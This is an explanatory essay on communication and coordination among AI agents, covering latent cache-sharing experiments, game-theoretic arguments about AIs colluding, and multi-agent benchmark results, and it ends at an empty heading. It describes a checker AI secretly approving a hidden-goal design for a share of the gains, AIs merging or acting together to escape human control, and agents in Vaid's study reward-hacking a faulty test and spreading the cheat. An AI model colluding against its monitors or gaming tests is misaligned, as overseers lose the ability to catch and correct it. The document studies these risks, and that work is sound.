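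A receiver's score might improve with any cache at all, so an improved score can't show that the receiver used the message's content. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested this by giving the receiver a well-formed cache from a different question. They also built a task that the receiver couldn't do alone. The sender saw four pairs of made-up words, such as "invyqqz" and "zevrlel", and the receiver had to say which word went with which. The table gives the results for LatentMAS with the model Qwen3-8B.

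| Task | Right cache (% correct) | Wrong cache (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up words only the sender saw | 100 | 11 |
| School mathematics | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| School science | 96.6 | 97.0 |
| Medical exam questions | 75.2 | 74.8 |

The first row shows that the channel works. With the wrong cache, the receiver scored below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options, because it often relied on that cache and gave the answer that fitted the other question.

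On the ordinary tests, the receiver did no better with a cache made from the same question than with one made from a different question. Replacing the cache with random numbers destroyed the receiver's performance, so the cache did affect its answers. But the receiver was also given the question, so it needed little of what the sender had worked out. On the medical questions, a cache of zeros lowered the receiver's score by 14.7 points, while a cache about another person's symptoms barely lowered it. A gain on such tests is therefore weak evidence that machines exchange thoughts.

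Cheng and colleagues also ran the made-up-word test on the fuser that Fu's team had released. The receiver answered about 23 per cent correctly whether it was given the right cache or the wrong one, and nearly 100 per cent when it read the facts as text. Fu's team had trained the fuser with both models looking at the same question, so the test differed from its training, and Cheng and colleagues don't conclude that its reported gains are false. A third system, which sends only 11 of 36 layers, transmitted part of the message, scoring 32 per cent with the right cache and 23 per cent with the wrong one.

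Chen and colleagues found the same dependence on what information the receiver already has. They deleted parts of a cache that one copy of Qwen3-4B sent to another. When the receiver could also read the question, it scored 88 per cent on school mathematics with only 10 of the cache's 288 groups of keys and values, compared with 92 per cent with all of them. When it couldn't, its accuracy stayed low even with 150 groups. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* shrinks the messages by sending the cache of a single layer. A small cache may be enough only if the receiver has already read the same text.

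Chen's team then trained converters that first learn to reproduce the cache the receiver would have made itself. With these converters, models of three different sizes answered 82 to 91 per cent of the school mathematics questions without seeing them, and a model from the French company Mistral could pass its cache to a Qwen model. When the receivers got text messages instead, again without seeing the questions, they answered only 19 to 57 per cent. This is a weak comparison, since a sender that simply forwarded the question would presumably have done far better.

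Their test with three agents has a stronger comparison. Two agents each read a document before any question was asked, and a third then had to combine information from both to answer one. In one set-up, the third agent gave exactly the right answer 56 per cent of the time from the caches and 24 per cent from the full text of the documents. A single model given the question and every document together did so 36 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues infer that how evidence is represented matters, as well as whether it is available. But the converters had also trained on this kind of task, which could explain much of the lead, since a cache can't contain more facts than the documents it came from. On two of the three tests outside the training material, text usually did better when both models saw the question.

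All these experiments used small models, with at most 14 billion weights, and only a few agents. Connecting different models also requires a separate converter for each pair in each direction, so ten different models would need 90 converters, while they would need none if they all wrote English.

### What agents use in practice

The agents that people use in 2026 mostly exchange text, either as ordinary sentences or in structured fields. Zou and colleagues call text the "lingua franca" of systems built from several language models. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey of the alternatives, says that groups of agents have traditionally relied on natural language.

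There are practical reasons for this. Customers of the big AI companies can usually send a model text, images or files, but they can't reach its cache. An agent that books a flight has to work with the airline's software, whoever built it. Text also leaves a record that people can check when something goes wrong. Cheng and colleagues point out that a cache leaves no transcript that people can read directly, although LatentMAS has a "debug mode" that translates its latent thoughts into words. Even in text, models may pass on information in ways that human readers don't notice.

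Companies store and reuse caches on a large scale, mainly to avoid reprocessing the same document when many requests begin with it. A company could also let copies of its own model exchange caches without telling anyone. It has the strongest reason to do so, because its copies already share a format and exchanging caches would save the time they spend writing.

### Two stories about secret languages

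Two popular stories seem to show that machines have already stopped using human language. In the summer of 2017, newspapers reported that Facebook had shut down two chatbots after they invented their own language. The bots came from a study by Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook on teaching software to negotiate. Two bots had to divide books, hats and balls, which were worth different amounts to each bot. They learned first from thousands of human negotiations and then by practising against each other for points.

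The points depended only on the deal, so the bots gained nothing by keeping to good English. When the researchers let both bots keep learning, their messages drifted into strings like "balls have zero to me to me to me". The repetition may have been a crude way to express quantity. The researchers wanted bots that could bargain with people, so they kept one bot's language fixed during practice, which largely solved the problem. Dhruv Batra, one of the team, objected at the time that changing an experiment's settings is not the same as shutting down an AI. Even when their grammar broke down, the bots were still sending each other English words one at a time, rather than communicating through a direct channel.

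The other story began with a video in February 2025. An AI agent phones a hotel about a wedding, and another AI agent answers. Once they identify each other as AI, they switch from speech to chirps. Anton Pidkuiko and Boris Starkov, whose code Fu and colleagues cite, built the demonstration, called GibberLink, at a hackathon. They had instructed the agents to switch, but many viewers thought the agents had made up a machine language on the spot.

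The chirps come from existing software that turns text into sound, much as a dial-up modem or a fax machine does. The video shows the English sentences on the screen as the agents send them. The software transmits roughly 8 to 16 characters per second, which is no faster than ordinary talking, but it avoids the computing needed to produce and recognise a human voice. Two agents that could reach each other over the Internet wouldn't need the chirps, because they could send the text directly.

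## The argument that AI systems would act together

Easy communication doesn't make machines act together, so anyone who predicts that they will needs a separate argument. The two agents in the GibberLink video understood each other perfectly, but one was calling for a customer planning a wedding and the other was answering for a hotel. If they had discussed the price, their goals would have conflicted.

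"Acting together" also covers several things that people tend to run together:

- Communicating means exchanging information. Bidders at an auction hear every offer and still try to beat each other.
- Coordinating means choosing actions that fit together. Two strangers in a narrow corridor each step to the right, without a word, and walk on to different places.
- Colluding means coordinating at the expense of a third party. Shops can do this without talking, even if each wants only its own profit.
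- Sharing a goal means wanting the same outcome. Two charities may both want to end malaria, never have heard of each other, and send nets to the same village.

*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of sellers who promise to match any competitor's price. Suppose two shops sell the same kettle for £50, the price a monopolist would choose. Normally, either could win the other's customers by charging £49. If both have promised to match, a £1 cut wins no customers and loses £1 on every sale, so both stay at £50 and customers pay more, even though the shops have never discussed prices.

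### From cheap messages to a common front

The argument that AI systems would act together has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Advanced AI systems can communicate cheaply.
2. They can verify each other's intentions.
3. They gain more by acting together than by acting separately.
4. They will therefore act as one, and may leave humans out.

The premise that AI systems can communicate with each other is hard to dispute, since they can do so easily even in plain text. Most of the dispute is about verification and whether the premises show that AI systems would act together.

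Yudkowsky gave the strongest version in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone. Yudkowsky imagines humanity alongside 20 superintelligences with different goals, and writes that the "natural and obvious equilibrium" is that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity". People can't join such a deal because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code, so they couldn't tell, as the other 19 could, whether it would keep its word.

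Yudkowsky argues against the plan of using one AI to check another. Suppose one system designs nanotechnology and has a hidden goal of filling the universe with staples, while the system that checks its designs has a hidden goal of filling it with paperclips. The designer could commit itself to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets the design through. If the checker can verify the commitment, it approves the design, because it would get half a universe of paperclips that way and none by doing its job honestly.

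This works even if the two systems have different goals, as long as each prefers the deal to whatever humans would leave it. The deal would fail if their goals were exact opposites, because any gain for one would be an equal loss for the other.

Yudkowsky concludes that any system of sufficiently intelligent agents can "probably" behave as a single agent. He doesn't specify how intelligent they must be, except that human-level intelligence is not enough to verify this kind of commitment. So the strong form of the argument isn't about the AI of 2026.

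### Merging and copying

In *trade or merge?*, the programmer Wei Dai (2008) used economics to reach a similar conclusion. Dai compared two AIs to two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because neither side knows everything. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to keep managers and staff working for the owners. Dai suggested that merging might be much more attractive to AIs, which could build a third AI to serve the aims of both.

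Suppose two AIs disagree about what to do with a valley, and each has a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score. The first gives 10 to a dam, 0 to a forest, and 7 to a small dam with some forest left. The second gives these outcomes 0, 10 and 7. If the two merge into one AI that averages their scores, it gives 5 to the dam, 5 to the forest and 7 to the small dam, so it builds the small dam. Each original AI scores that outcome at 7, which is better than the average of 5 it would get by tossing a coin for control of the valley. Neither can cheat the other later, because the merged AI has replaced them both.

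In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), Dai describes how AI systems could act together without relying on utility functions or deals between different AIs. Large companies have many advantages, but they eventually stop growing because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than the number of people. Ten employees form 45 pairs who might misunderstand or mistrust each other, and a thousand form 499,500. Much of the cost arises because people want different things, so they hide information, compete for promotion and need supervising. If all the workers were copies of one AGI that was loyal to the chief executive, nearly all of that cost would disappear, and the company could become far larger than any today. Dai sees no reason, on efficiency grounds alone, why copies of one AGI shouldn't run everything. Some countries might notice this, nationalise their whole economies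 and put them under a single AGI.

This is probably the more plausible route, since companies already run many copies of one model. But the copies act together because they serve one person or a small group, who keep their influence while everyone else loses it.

Dai's argument also addresses only the coordination problems that come from conflicting aims. A copy that runs a factory in Osaka still has information that a copy in Lagos lacks, and somebody has to decide what is worth reporting. Hanson has pointed out that a single very powerful system would have enormous internal coordination problems.

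### Two programs that read each other

The premise about verification has some real mathematics behind it. The usual setting is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses these payoffs, with A's first in each pair:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
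|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So A does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They end up with 1 each, though they could have had 2 each by cooperating. The players meet only once, so neither can punish the other later or earn a reputation.

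Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, changes one thing. Each player hands a computer a program that will choose for it, and each program can read the other's text. Both players submit this one:

*If the other program's text is the same as mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If A tries to do better with a different program, B's program finds that the texts differ and defects, which leaves A with at most 1. The same is true for B, so neither player can gain by switching alone. Tennenholtz calls such a pair a program equilibrium. The programs cooperate without trust or goodwill, because each contains a threat that the other can read in advance.

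But mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because if both players submit a program that always defects, neither can gain by switching. Tennenholtz proves that programs of this kind can support any achievable payoffs that leave each player with at least what it could secure alone, which here is 1. These payoffs can be very unequal. For example, the shared program could have B always cooperate and A cooperate only 60 per cent of the time, giving A an average of 2.4 and B 1.2. If A has already settled on this program, B does best to accept it, since any other program would get B no more than 1.

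But B could just as well have submitted the same program with the roles reversed, so that B gets 2.4 and A gets 1.2. If each player submits the version that favours itself, the texts differ, both programs defect, and each player gets 1. This is the same result as if neither program had read the other's code, because reading the code perfectly lets the players verify a deal but doesn't settle which deal to make.

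### Proof instead of matching

Matching texts is also a fragile test. Critch notes that adding a comment to one program makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Rewriting the program in another programming language has the same effect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

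A program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. When two FairBots meet, each one's choice seems to depend on the other choosing first, but they do cooperate. Critch reports putting the case to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, all of whom gave the wrong answer at first.

The reason is a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Under this theorem, if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for any statement P, it can also prove P. Here, P is "both FairBots cooperate". If there were a proof of P, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, which would make P true. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that this step involves only assuming a proof exists and working out from the code what would follow. The system can therefore prove "if P is provable,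 then P is true", so by Löb's theorem it can prove P. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

FairBot cooperates with differently written versions of itself, and no other program can exploit it as long as its logic proves only true statements. However, it also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, scoring 2 when it could have scored 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues also designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself but defects against the program that always cooperates.

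The original proofs put no limit on how long a program may search. Critch showed that FairBot still cooperates with itself when it can look only at proofs up to a fixed length, if the limit is high enough. Each program can instead run the other and see what it does. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, describe this approach as relatively robust because programs that act the same get the same treatment. Two programs that simply run each other would go on forever. But if each cooperates outright one time in twenty and otherwise copies what it sees, the chain ends after about twenty steps on average.

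### When the code is a neural network

The programs in these proofs are a few lines long, while a large model's behaviour comes from billions of weights or more. A computer can still check quickly whether two files of weights are identical. But a match is informative in Tennenholtz's game because the program's text contains the rule to cooperate with an identical program, and a file of weights has no such line. Matching weights would show only that the other party is the same model, which can haggle for a buyer in one conversation and for a seller in the next.

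If the models are different, one would have to predict the other's behavior from its weights, which nobody can do for a large network. Yudkowsky makes the same point in *AGI Ruin*, which calls today's models "giant inscrutable matrices". The essay answers that superintelligences wouldn't need proof, because they could estimate the probabilities.

How accurate their estimate must be depends on the stakes. Suppose that A's partner will defect if A defects, and will cooperate with probability p if A cooperates. With the payoffs above, A averages 2p by cooperating and gets 1 by defecting, so cooperating is better if p is above 50 per cent. Now suppose a betrayed cooperator loses 100 instead of getting 0. Cooperating is then better only if p is above 99 per cent. An AI that plotted against its developers might well face this second set of payoffs, if a single informer could get it deleted or retrained.

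An AI would also have to be able to verify that the code it has read is the code the other AI is running. Tennenholtz assumes a shared computer that both players trust to run the programs they submit. Companies with closed models keep their weights secret from competitors, and a model in use normally can't read even its own weights.

Much more capable systems might still be able to verify one another. But machines that could read neural networks might also help people inspect those networks for plots. People would then have to trust the machine that did the reading, which Yudkowsky thinks they can't do.

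### Goals inherited from rival owners

Two AI systems could also fail to cooperate because each is loyal to its owner. Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, argues that bargaining between several very powerful systems could fail catastrophically even if each is successfully aligned. If two hostile states each have an obedient AI, the AIs will also be hostile to each other, and each may correctly recognize that the other's intentions are bad.

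The two mirror-image programs can fail to reach a deal even when it would benefit both. Either program could raise its payoff from 1 to 1.2 by giving in, but each may hold out in the hope that the other gives in first. Machines may be better than people at avoiding some conflicts. States sometimes go to war because they disagree about who would win, and AIs that could show each other their true strength would have less to disagree about. They would still have to agree on how to divide the gains, and if they couldn't, the danger to humans would come from their failure to act together.

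### Drexler's separate systems

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, rejects the view that "the AIs" would be a group with a will of its own. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he objects that writers usually treat superintelligence as the mind of a single rational agent, an idea borrowed from idealised models of human decisions. Developers could instead build many systems, each with a limited task. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* describes how these systems could carry out a large project. Some models would compete to propose plans, and others to find faults in them. People would choose a plan, specialised agents would carry out pieces of it on fixed budgets, and separate systems would monitor the work and report to people.

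Drexler then asks what would make collusion succeed or fail, assuming the systems are individually untrustworthy:

| Helps collusion | Hinders collusion |
|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems |
| It works even if some don't join | One defector can ruin it |
| Similar systems with shared histories and goals | Diverse systems, some with opposed goals |
| Any system can contact any other | Limited channels |
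| Repeated dealings and visible actions | One-off decisions and limited visibility |
| Everyone knows all of the above | Systems lack a shared picture of their situation |

Developers have other reasons to want most of the conditions on the right. For example, diverse critics find more mistakes, and a system that starts each problem afresh gives more stable results. Drexler concludes that people could safely use superintelligent answers from systems they don't trust, including answers about AI safety.

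The chance that AI systems would all stay silent about a dangerous plan depends heavily on how alike they are. Suppose 20 systems review such a plan, and each has a 20 per cent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 stay silent is 0.8 to the twentieth power, or about 1.2 per cent. If they are so alike that they always decide the same way, the chance is 80 per cent, the same as with a single reviewer.

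Twenty superintelligent, general-purpose systems that know their situation and have long-term plans may find a way round the restrictions, since all 20 would gain by it. Yudkowsky imagines systems of this kind. It is much less clear that a system would do this if it sees one engineering question and then starts again. Yudkowsky and Drexler disagree partly about which kind of AI people will build. Drexler's design protects only those who follow it. A company that runs a thousand copies of one model, lets them share notes and keeps them on the same project for weeks has created several of the conditions in the left-hand column.

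### Hanson on law and competition

Hanson expects competition to keep AI systems from acting together, without any special design. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he calls the most likely future "lawful capitalism", with rapid but mostly gradual change. In that future, many organisations supply many AIs, and the best AI in each area has competitors that are nearly as good. Customers and the law punish suppliers whose products misbehave, so suppliers test their products and watch them closely. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson calls it quite implausible that all AGIs would naturally merge into one system and defeat these checks.

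Hanson takes seriously what he calls a "grabby" revolution, in which a coalition of AIs and their human allies seizes everyone else's property. But that danger exists without AI, since working adults could kill all the retirees and take their savings. In Hanson's view, economists attribute the workers' restraint less to kindness than to fear of punishment and disapproval, the difficulty of organising a revolution, and the fear that the next one will target those who started the first. An AI that helped dispossess humans would show other AIs how to dispossess the weakest party, which might then be itself.

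Hanson also describes how local knowledge could make an AI harder for its human owners to control. Whoever does a job usually knows more about it than a distant owner does, and can use that knowledge for their own benefit. Hanson's point ought to apply equally to a coalition of AIs, whose members would each know things about their own work that the others couldn't easily check.

Hanson compared humans in an age of superior robots to pensioners choosing a country to retire to. Humans would have few skills to offer, but they would be safe as long as the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected human property. Dai objects in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* that AIs that can merge don't need laws among themselves, so they would have no reason to keep the ones that protect people. Merging would also remove their fear of being the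 next to lose their property. Dai adds that an AI that lets people shut it down might be unable to merge with one that doesn't, so safer systems could lose out to a coalition they can't join.

Retirees aren't a perfect comparison either. Workers have parents and expect to grow old themselves, while no AI expects to become human. Rivals can also join forces against outsiders. European powers fought each other for centuries and still divided up most of Africa. But Africans hadn't built the Europeans, tested them and put them to work for rival employers, as humans do with AIs. Hanson's argument is strongest while humans still control the courts and the power supply, and gets weaker as AIs take over law enforcement.

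### Alike without an agreement

Both sides mostly argue about whether AIs could reach a bargain and keep it, but copies of one model may not need a bargain. Barasz and colleagues quote an argument that two fully rational players in the prisoner's dilemma should expect to make the same choice, because both are reasoning correctly about the same problem. They will then get 2 each if they cooperate or 1 each if they defect, so both should cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning "superrationality". It is controversial when applied to people, who are never similar enough to be sure they will choose alike, but more convincing for two copies of a model with the same weights and instructions.

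Copies can also act alike without reasoning about each other. If training leaves a model prone to overlook a certain kind of fault, one copy may introduce the fault when writing code and another may miss it when reviewing that code. This looks like collusion to an outsider, but the copies have no plan to discover, and blocking communication between them wouldn't help. Of the measures in Drexler's table, only diversity addresses this problem. Even another company's model may not be different enough if it learned from much the same data.

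Copies of a model with identical weights can still have different goals. If one copy negotiates the price for a seller and another for the buyer, their interests are opposed even though they share the same habits. Randomness in word choice can also make two copies diverge from the same starting point. Experiments are needed to find out how often real agents act together.

### An explosion made of many minds

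Copies of an AI system could be powerful as a group whether or not they turn against anyone. *AGIs as collectives* observes that chimpanzees lost out to millions of humans who learned from each other, not to any one brilliant human. Even a developer who trains a single AGI will want to copy it and let the copies share what they find.

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, who belong to a Google research team, call the idea of one mind raising itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong". They argue that every earlier leap in intelligence was social. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew larger, and language let each generation build on the last. Writing, law and bureaucracy then allowed institutions to do what no member could do alone. Sumerian grain accounting worked even though the scribes who kept the accounts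 didn't understand its role in the economy.

Evans and colleagues report that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, produce something like a debate, with different voices that question and correct each other. Rewarding models only for right answers made this behaviour more common, although nobody had trained them to do it. Strengthening the debate also improved accuracy on hard problems. Evans and colleagues expect the next major advance to come from billions of people and even more AI agents, working in groups that form for a task and then dissolve. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy a part of the problem and combine the results.

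Good's intelligence explosion needs one machine that surpasses every person and then designs a better one. In the social account, no member has to surpass anyone, because the gains come from how the members divide the work, argue and check each other. People also remain part of the system. Good's machine is the last invention they need to make, but Evans and colleagues think people will have to keep inventing institutions, such as AI counterparts of courts and markets. They want government AI systems to audit company ones as a check on company power.

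The historical examples are good evidence that groups matter, but they don't rule out a single dominant system. The debate inside a reasoning model takes place within one set of weights that one company owns. A machine that surpassed everyone by arguing with itself would still be ultraintelligent under Good's definition, which doesn't specify how the machine has to work internally. The essay also gives no rate of growth and no reason why the government's auditor and the company's AI wouldn't reach an agreement, as Yudkowsky's paperclip and staple makers do.

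A social explosion might even depend on the machines acting separately. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) describes a society of agents living in a simulated world on ever faster computers. If the agents are free to compete for computing power, evolutionary pressure should make them more and more intelligent. A world with a single inhabitant, or a tightly controlled society, would lack that pressure. Merging would spare the machines the effort of competing, but it might also end the competition that was making them more intelligent.

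## What experiments with groups of AI agents show

The argument that AI systems would form a common front assumes that they can communicate easily, verify each other's intentions and gain by acting together. Researchers have now put many current models to work in groups, and the results provide much more evidence on some of these assumptions than on others. Most of it is about whether a team does a job better than a single agent.

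### When a team beats one agent

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In the second, they debated. In the third, a coordinator assigned the work and checked it. The fourth had both a coordinator and direct discussion between agents. The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, giving teams and single agents the same computing budget. The last column of the table shows the change relative to the single agent's score.

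| Task | One agent (% solved) | Best kind of team (% solved) | Change, from worst to best kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8 | 34.7 | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | 66.4 | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | 35.0 | −19% to +2% |
| Software repair | 52.2 | 51.1 | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8 | 34.6 | −70% to −39% |

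The average change was −0.3 per cent, but results varied with the kind of task. Teams did best on work that splits into independent parts. To analyse a merger, one member could read the regulatory news, another the company's filings, and a third could assess the effect on operations. Teams did worst in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one member to the recipe, another to the inventory, which everyone could already see, and a third to the crafting, then used much of its budget on messages.

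Adding agents also tended to lower performance when a single agent could already solve more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. However, one kind of team did better than a single agent on the office tasks, even though the single agent solved 63 per cent of them.

Teams of AI agents can multiply mistakes, but the size of the effect depends on the measure. Kim and colleagues used records of the agents' work to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. They put the factor at 17.2 when nobody checks the members' work and 4.4 when a coordinator does. The average share of tasks failed rose much less, from 53 per cent for single agents to 63 per cent for unchecked teams, a factor of about 1.2.

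*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) describes the standard catalogue of such failures, MAST, which lists fourteen recurring types drawn from hundreds of annotated runs. They fall into three groups: poor specification of the job, misalignment between agents, and failure to check the result. Poor specifications and missing checks can also ruin a single agent's work, so a team can fail for reasons other than poor cooperation. The paper argues that developers also need a separate list for each system, because systems differ so much in their tools, roles and subject matter.

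### Talk or extra computing?

Many studies give a team more computing than the single agent it competes with, and the extra computing alone can explain a gain. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies for this problem. Teams beat a single agent that gave one answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those the advantage disappeared when the single agent could make several attempts. Teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than baselines with several attempts or a matched budget.

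In one of the audited studies, by Choi and colleagues, a single answer was right 67.0 per cent of the time, and a debate between five agents raised this to 71.5 per cent. The debate looks useful by that comparison. But a majority vote on the five agents' first answers, before any debate, was right 74.7 per cent of the time, so the discussion had made the group less accurate.

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) found that single agents matched or beat teams on questions with several linked steps when both were allowed the same amount of thinking. They expect teams to become competitive when a single agent can't make good use of all the material it is given. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that teams designed automatically by software did consistently worse than a single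 agent given several attempts, and cost up to ten times as much.

Agents should gain little from talking to each other on ordinary tests, where they all start with the same information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that in this case no discussion can add information. Discussion can still help by extending the time spent thinking about the problem, but so can letting one agent reason for longer. A fairer test of communication gives each agent different facts.

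Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports such a test. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, for example in hiring. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, while the facts known to only one member pointed to the right one. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time. Groups running the other models did so 17 to 36 per cent of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Sending messages took almost no effort, but a member still had to recognise that its own information was decisive, and the others had to believe it. A faster channel, such as latent communication, wouldn't by itself solve either problem.

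### Newer models

The strongest models in Kim and colleagues' study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all more than a year old by December 2026. Teams have done better in later results. R&D World (2026) tabulates Anthropic's figures for BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, where Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0 per cent as a single agent and 93.3 per cent as a team. The team made over two-fifths fewer errors, even though the single agent's score was already far above the 45 per cent at which extra agents were expected to start doing harm. The earlier finding was about equal budgets, and the team may have used much more computing, so this result doesn't refute it. A company with computing to spare may still choose to use a team.

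*AutoSwarm* (2026), a system that organises agents into teams, raised pass rates on long command-line tasks by 10 to 15 percentage points with three models. These gains are averages of only two runs, though every model improved in both.

Anthropic set 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, with a shared forum where they could divide the work. The agents ran Claude Mythos Preview and found 266 flaws while generating 27 million tokens. Separate agents, each assigned to one part of the code, found 21 flaws while generating 6.5 million. The group with the forum found about three times as many flaws per token, but roughly half of its flaws were in places where the separate agents had no instructions to look. In the areas both methods covered, the number of tokens per flaw was similar. The two methods had only 12 flaws in common, so the freedom to choose where to search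 affected which flaws the agents found more than how many tokens they needed to find each one.

Finding flaws is easy to divide up, because an agent that misses a flaw doesn't spoil the others' work. In a harder test, Anthropic had up to 80 agents build a computer game together in 12 hours. Agents running the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 often made conflicting changes to the code, and they abandoned most of their changes. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflict by rarely editing each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared code and got most of their changes accepted. All the games were bad, and appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

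Coordination takes work for AI agents as well as people. In app development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight and rose in larger ones. This counts against the idea that copies of an AI could form an organisation of any size with almost no overhead. But the limitation may be temporary, since many current teams rely on prompts to make agents cooperate. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that developers will train agents directly for cooperation.

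### Acting alike without an agreement

When AI agents finish a job together, they are following their owner's instructions, whereas the prediction that machines will form a common front is about behaviour that nobody ordered. Agents can also end up behaving alike for quite different reasons.

| Explanation | Why the agents act alike | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | One agent sees what another did and copies it | Hiding the first agent's work |
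| Convention | Each agent gains by matching the others | Removing the reward for matching |
| Shared origin | The same training leads to the same choice | Using different models |
| Agreement | The agents exchange proposals and accept one | Blocking their messages |

The kind of deal Yudkowsky describes between AIs with different goals requires them to agree. The other three can also be dangerous, but they need different precautions.

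Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested four models, each in groups of 24 copies. In each round, two random agents separately picked a letter from a list of ten. They each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could remember only its last five games, and nobody had told it that it belonged to a group. At first the agents mostly failed to match. With three of the four models, the whole group was using the same letter by about round 15. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

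Shared training alone can't explain this, since the copies would then have matched from the start. But the model did influence which letter won. When Llama 3.1 had to choose between Q and M, it first picked M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is statistically no different from a coin toss, so a developer who tested one agent on its own would have found no bias. By the third game the figure was 56.3 per cent, because the model reacted differently to the same pattern of successes and failures depending on which letter was involved. Further games amplified the difference.

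The researchers also added agents that always used a rival letter. These agents had to make up between 2 and 67 per cent of the group to overturn the convention, depending on the model and the letter. The experiments used models from 2023 and 2024 in a game that rewarded agents for choosing the same letter, and the letters had no other importance. The results show that a group can coordinate without a leader or a plan, but not that agents would coordinate without a reward for matching.

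### Cheating that spreads

Vaid (2026) studied imitation in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round (*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*). The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. They were instructed not to tailor code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task. An agent could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

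When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's code, which an automatic check marked "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model Vaid tested and in two open models, but not in Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This suggests that even a strong social effect can depend on how a developer trained the model.

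Vaid considers two explanations. The accepted cheat may act as permission, or it may simply show the agent how to pass. There is evidence for both. A sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat, although they had no example to copy. In another experiment, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent. This suggests that permission matters, but most agents still copied the cheat. In a test with an AI reviewer, the reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats still cheated.

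The agents don't seem to have conspired. When the cheater posted a message recommending the method, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 without the message. An honest agent's warning cut the number to 18. Once the system had accepted the cheat, warnings worked much less well, and 82 per cent of agents still cheated.

The habit of cheating also carried over to a new problem. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. The weights never changed, so most of the habit depended on the conversation and was lost when a fresh agent took over.

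Vaid planted one persistent cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours, none of it labelled. On one problem, the share of cheats rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. But on a second problem, which made up a third of the submissions, no agent followed the planted cheater. The spread evidently depends heavily on the task. Every task in the study was a programming problem with a faulty test.

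### The same choice, with or without messages

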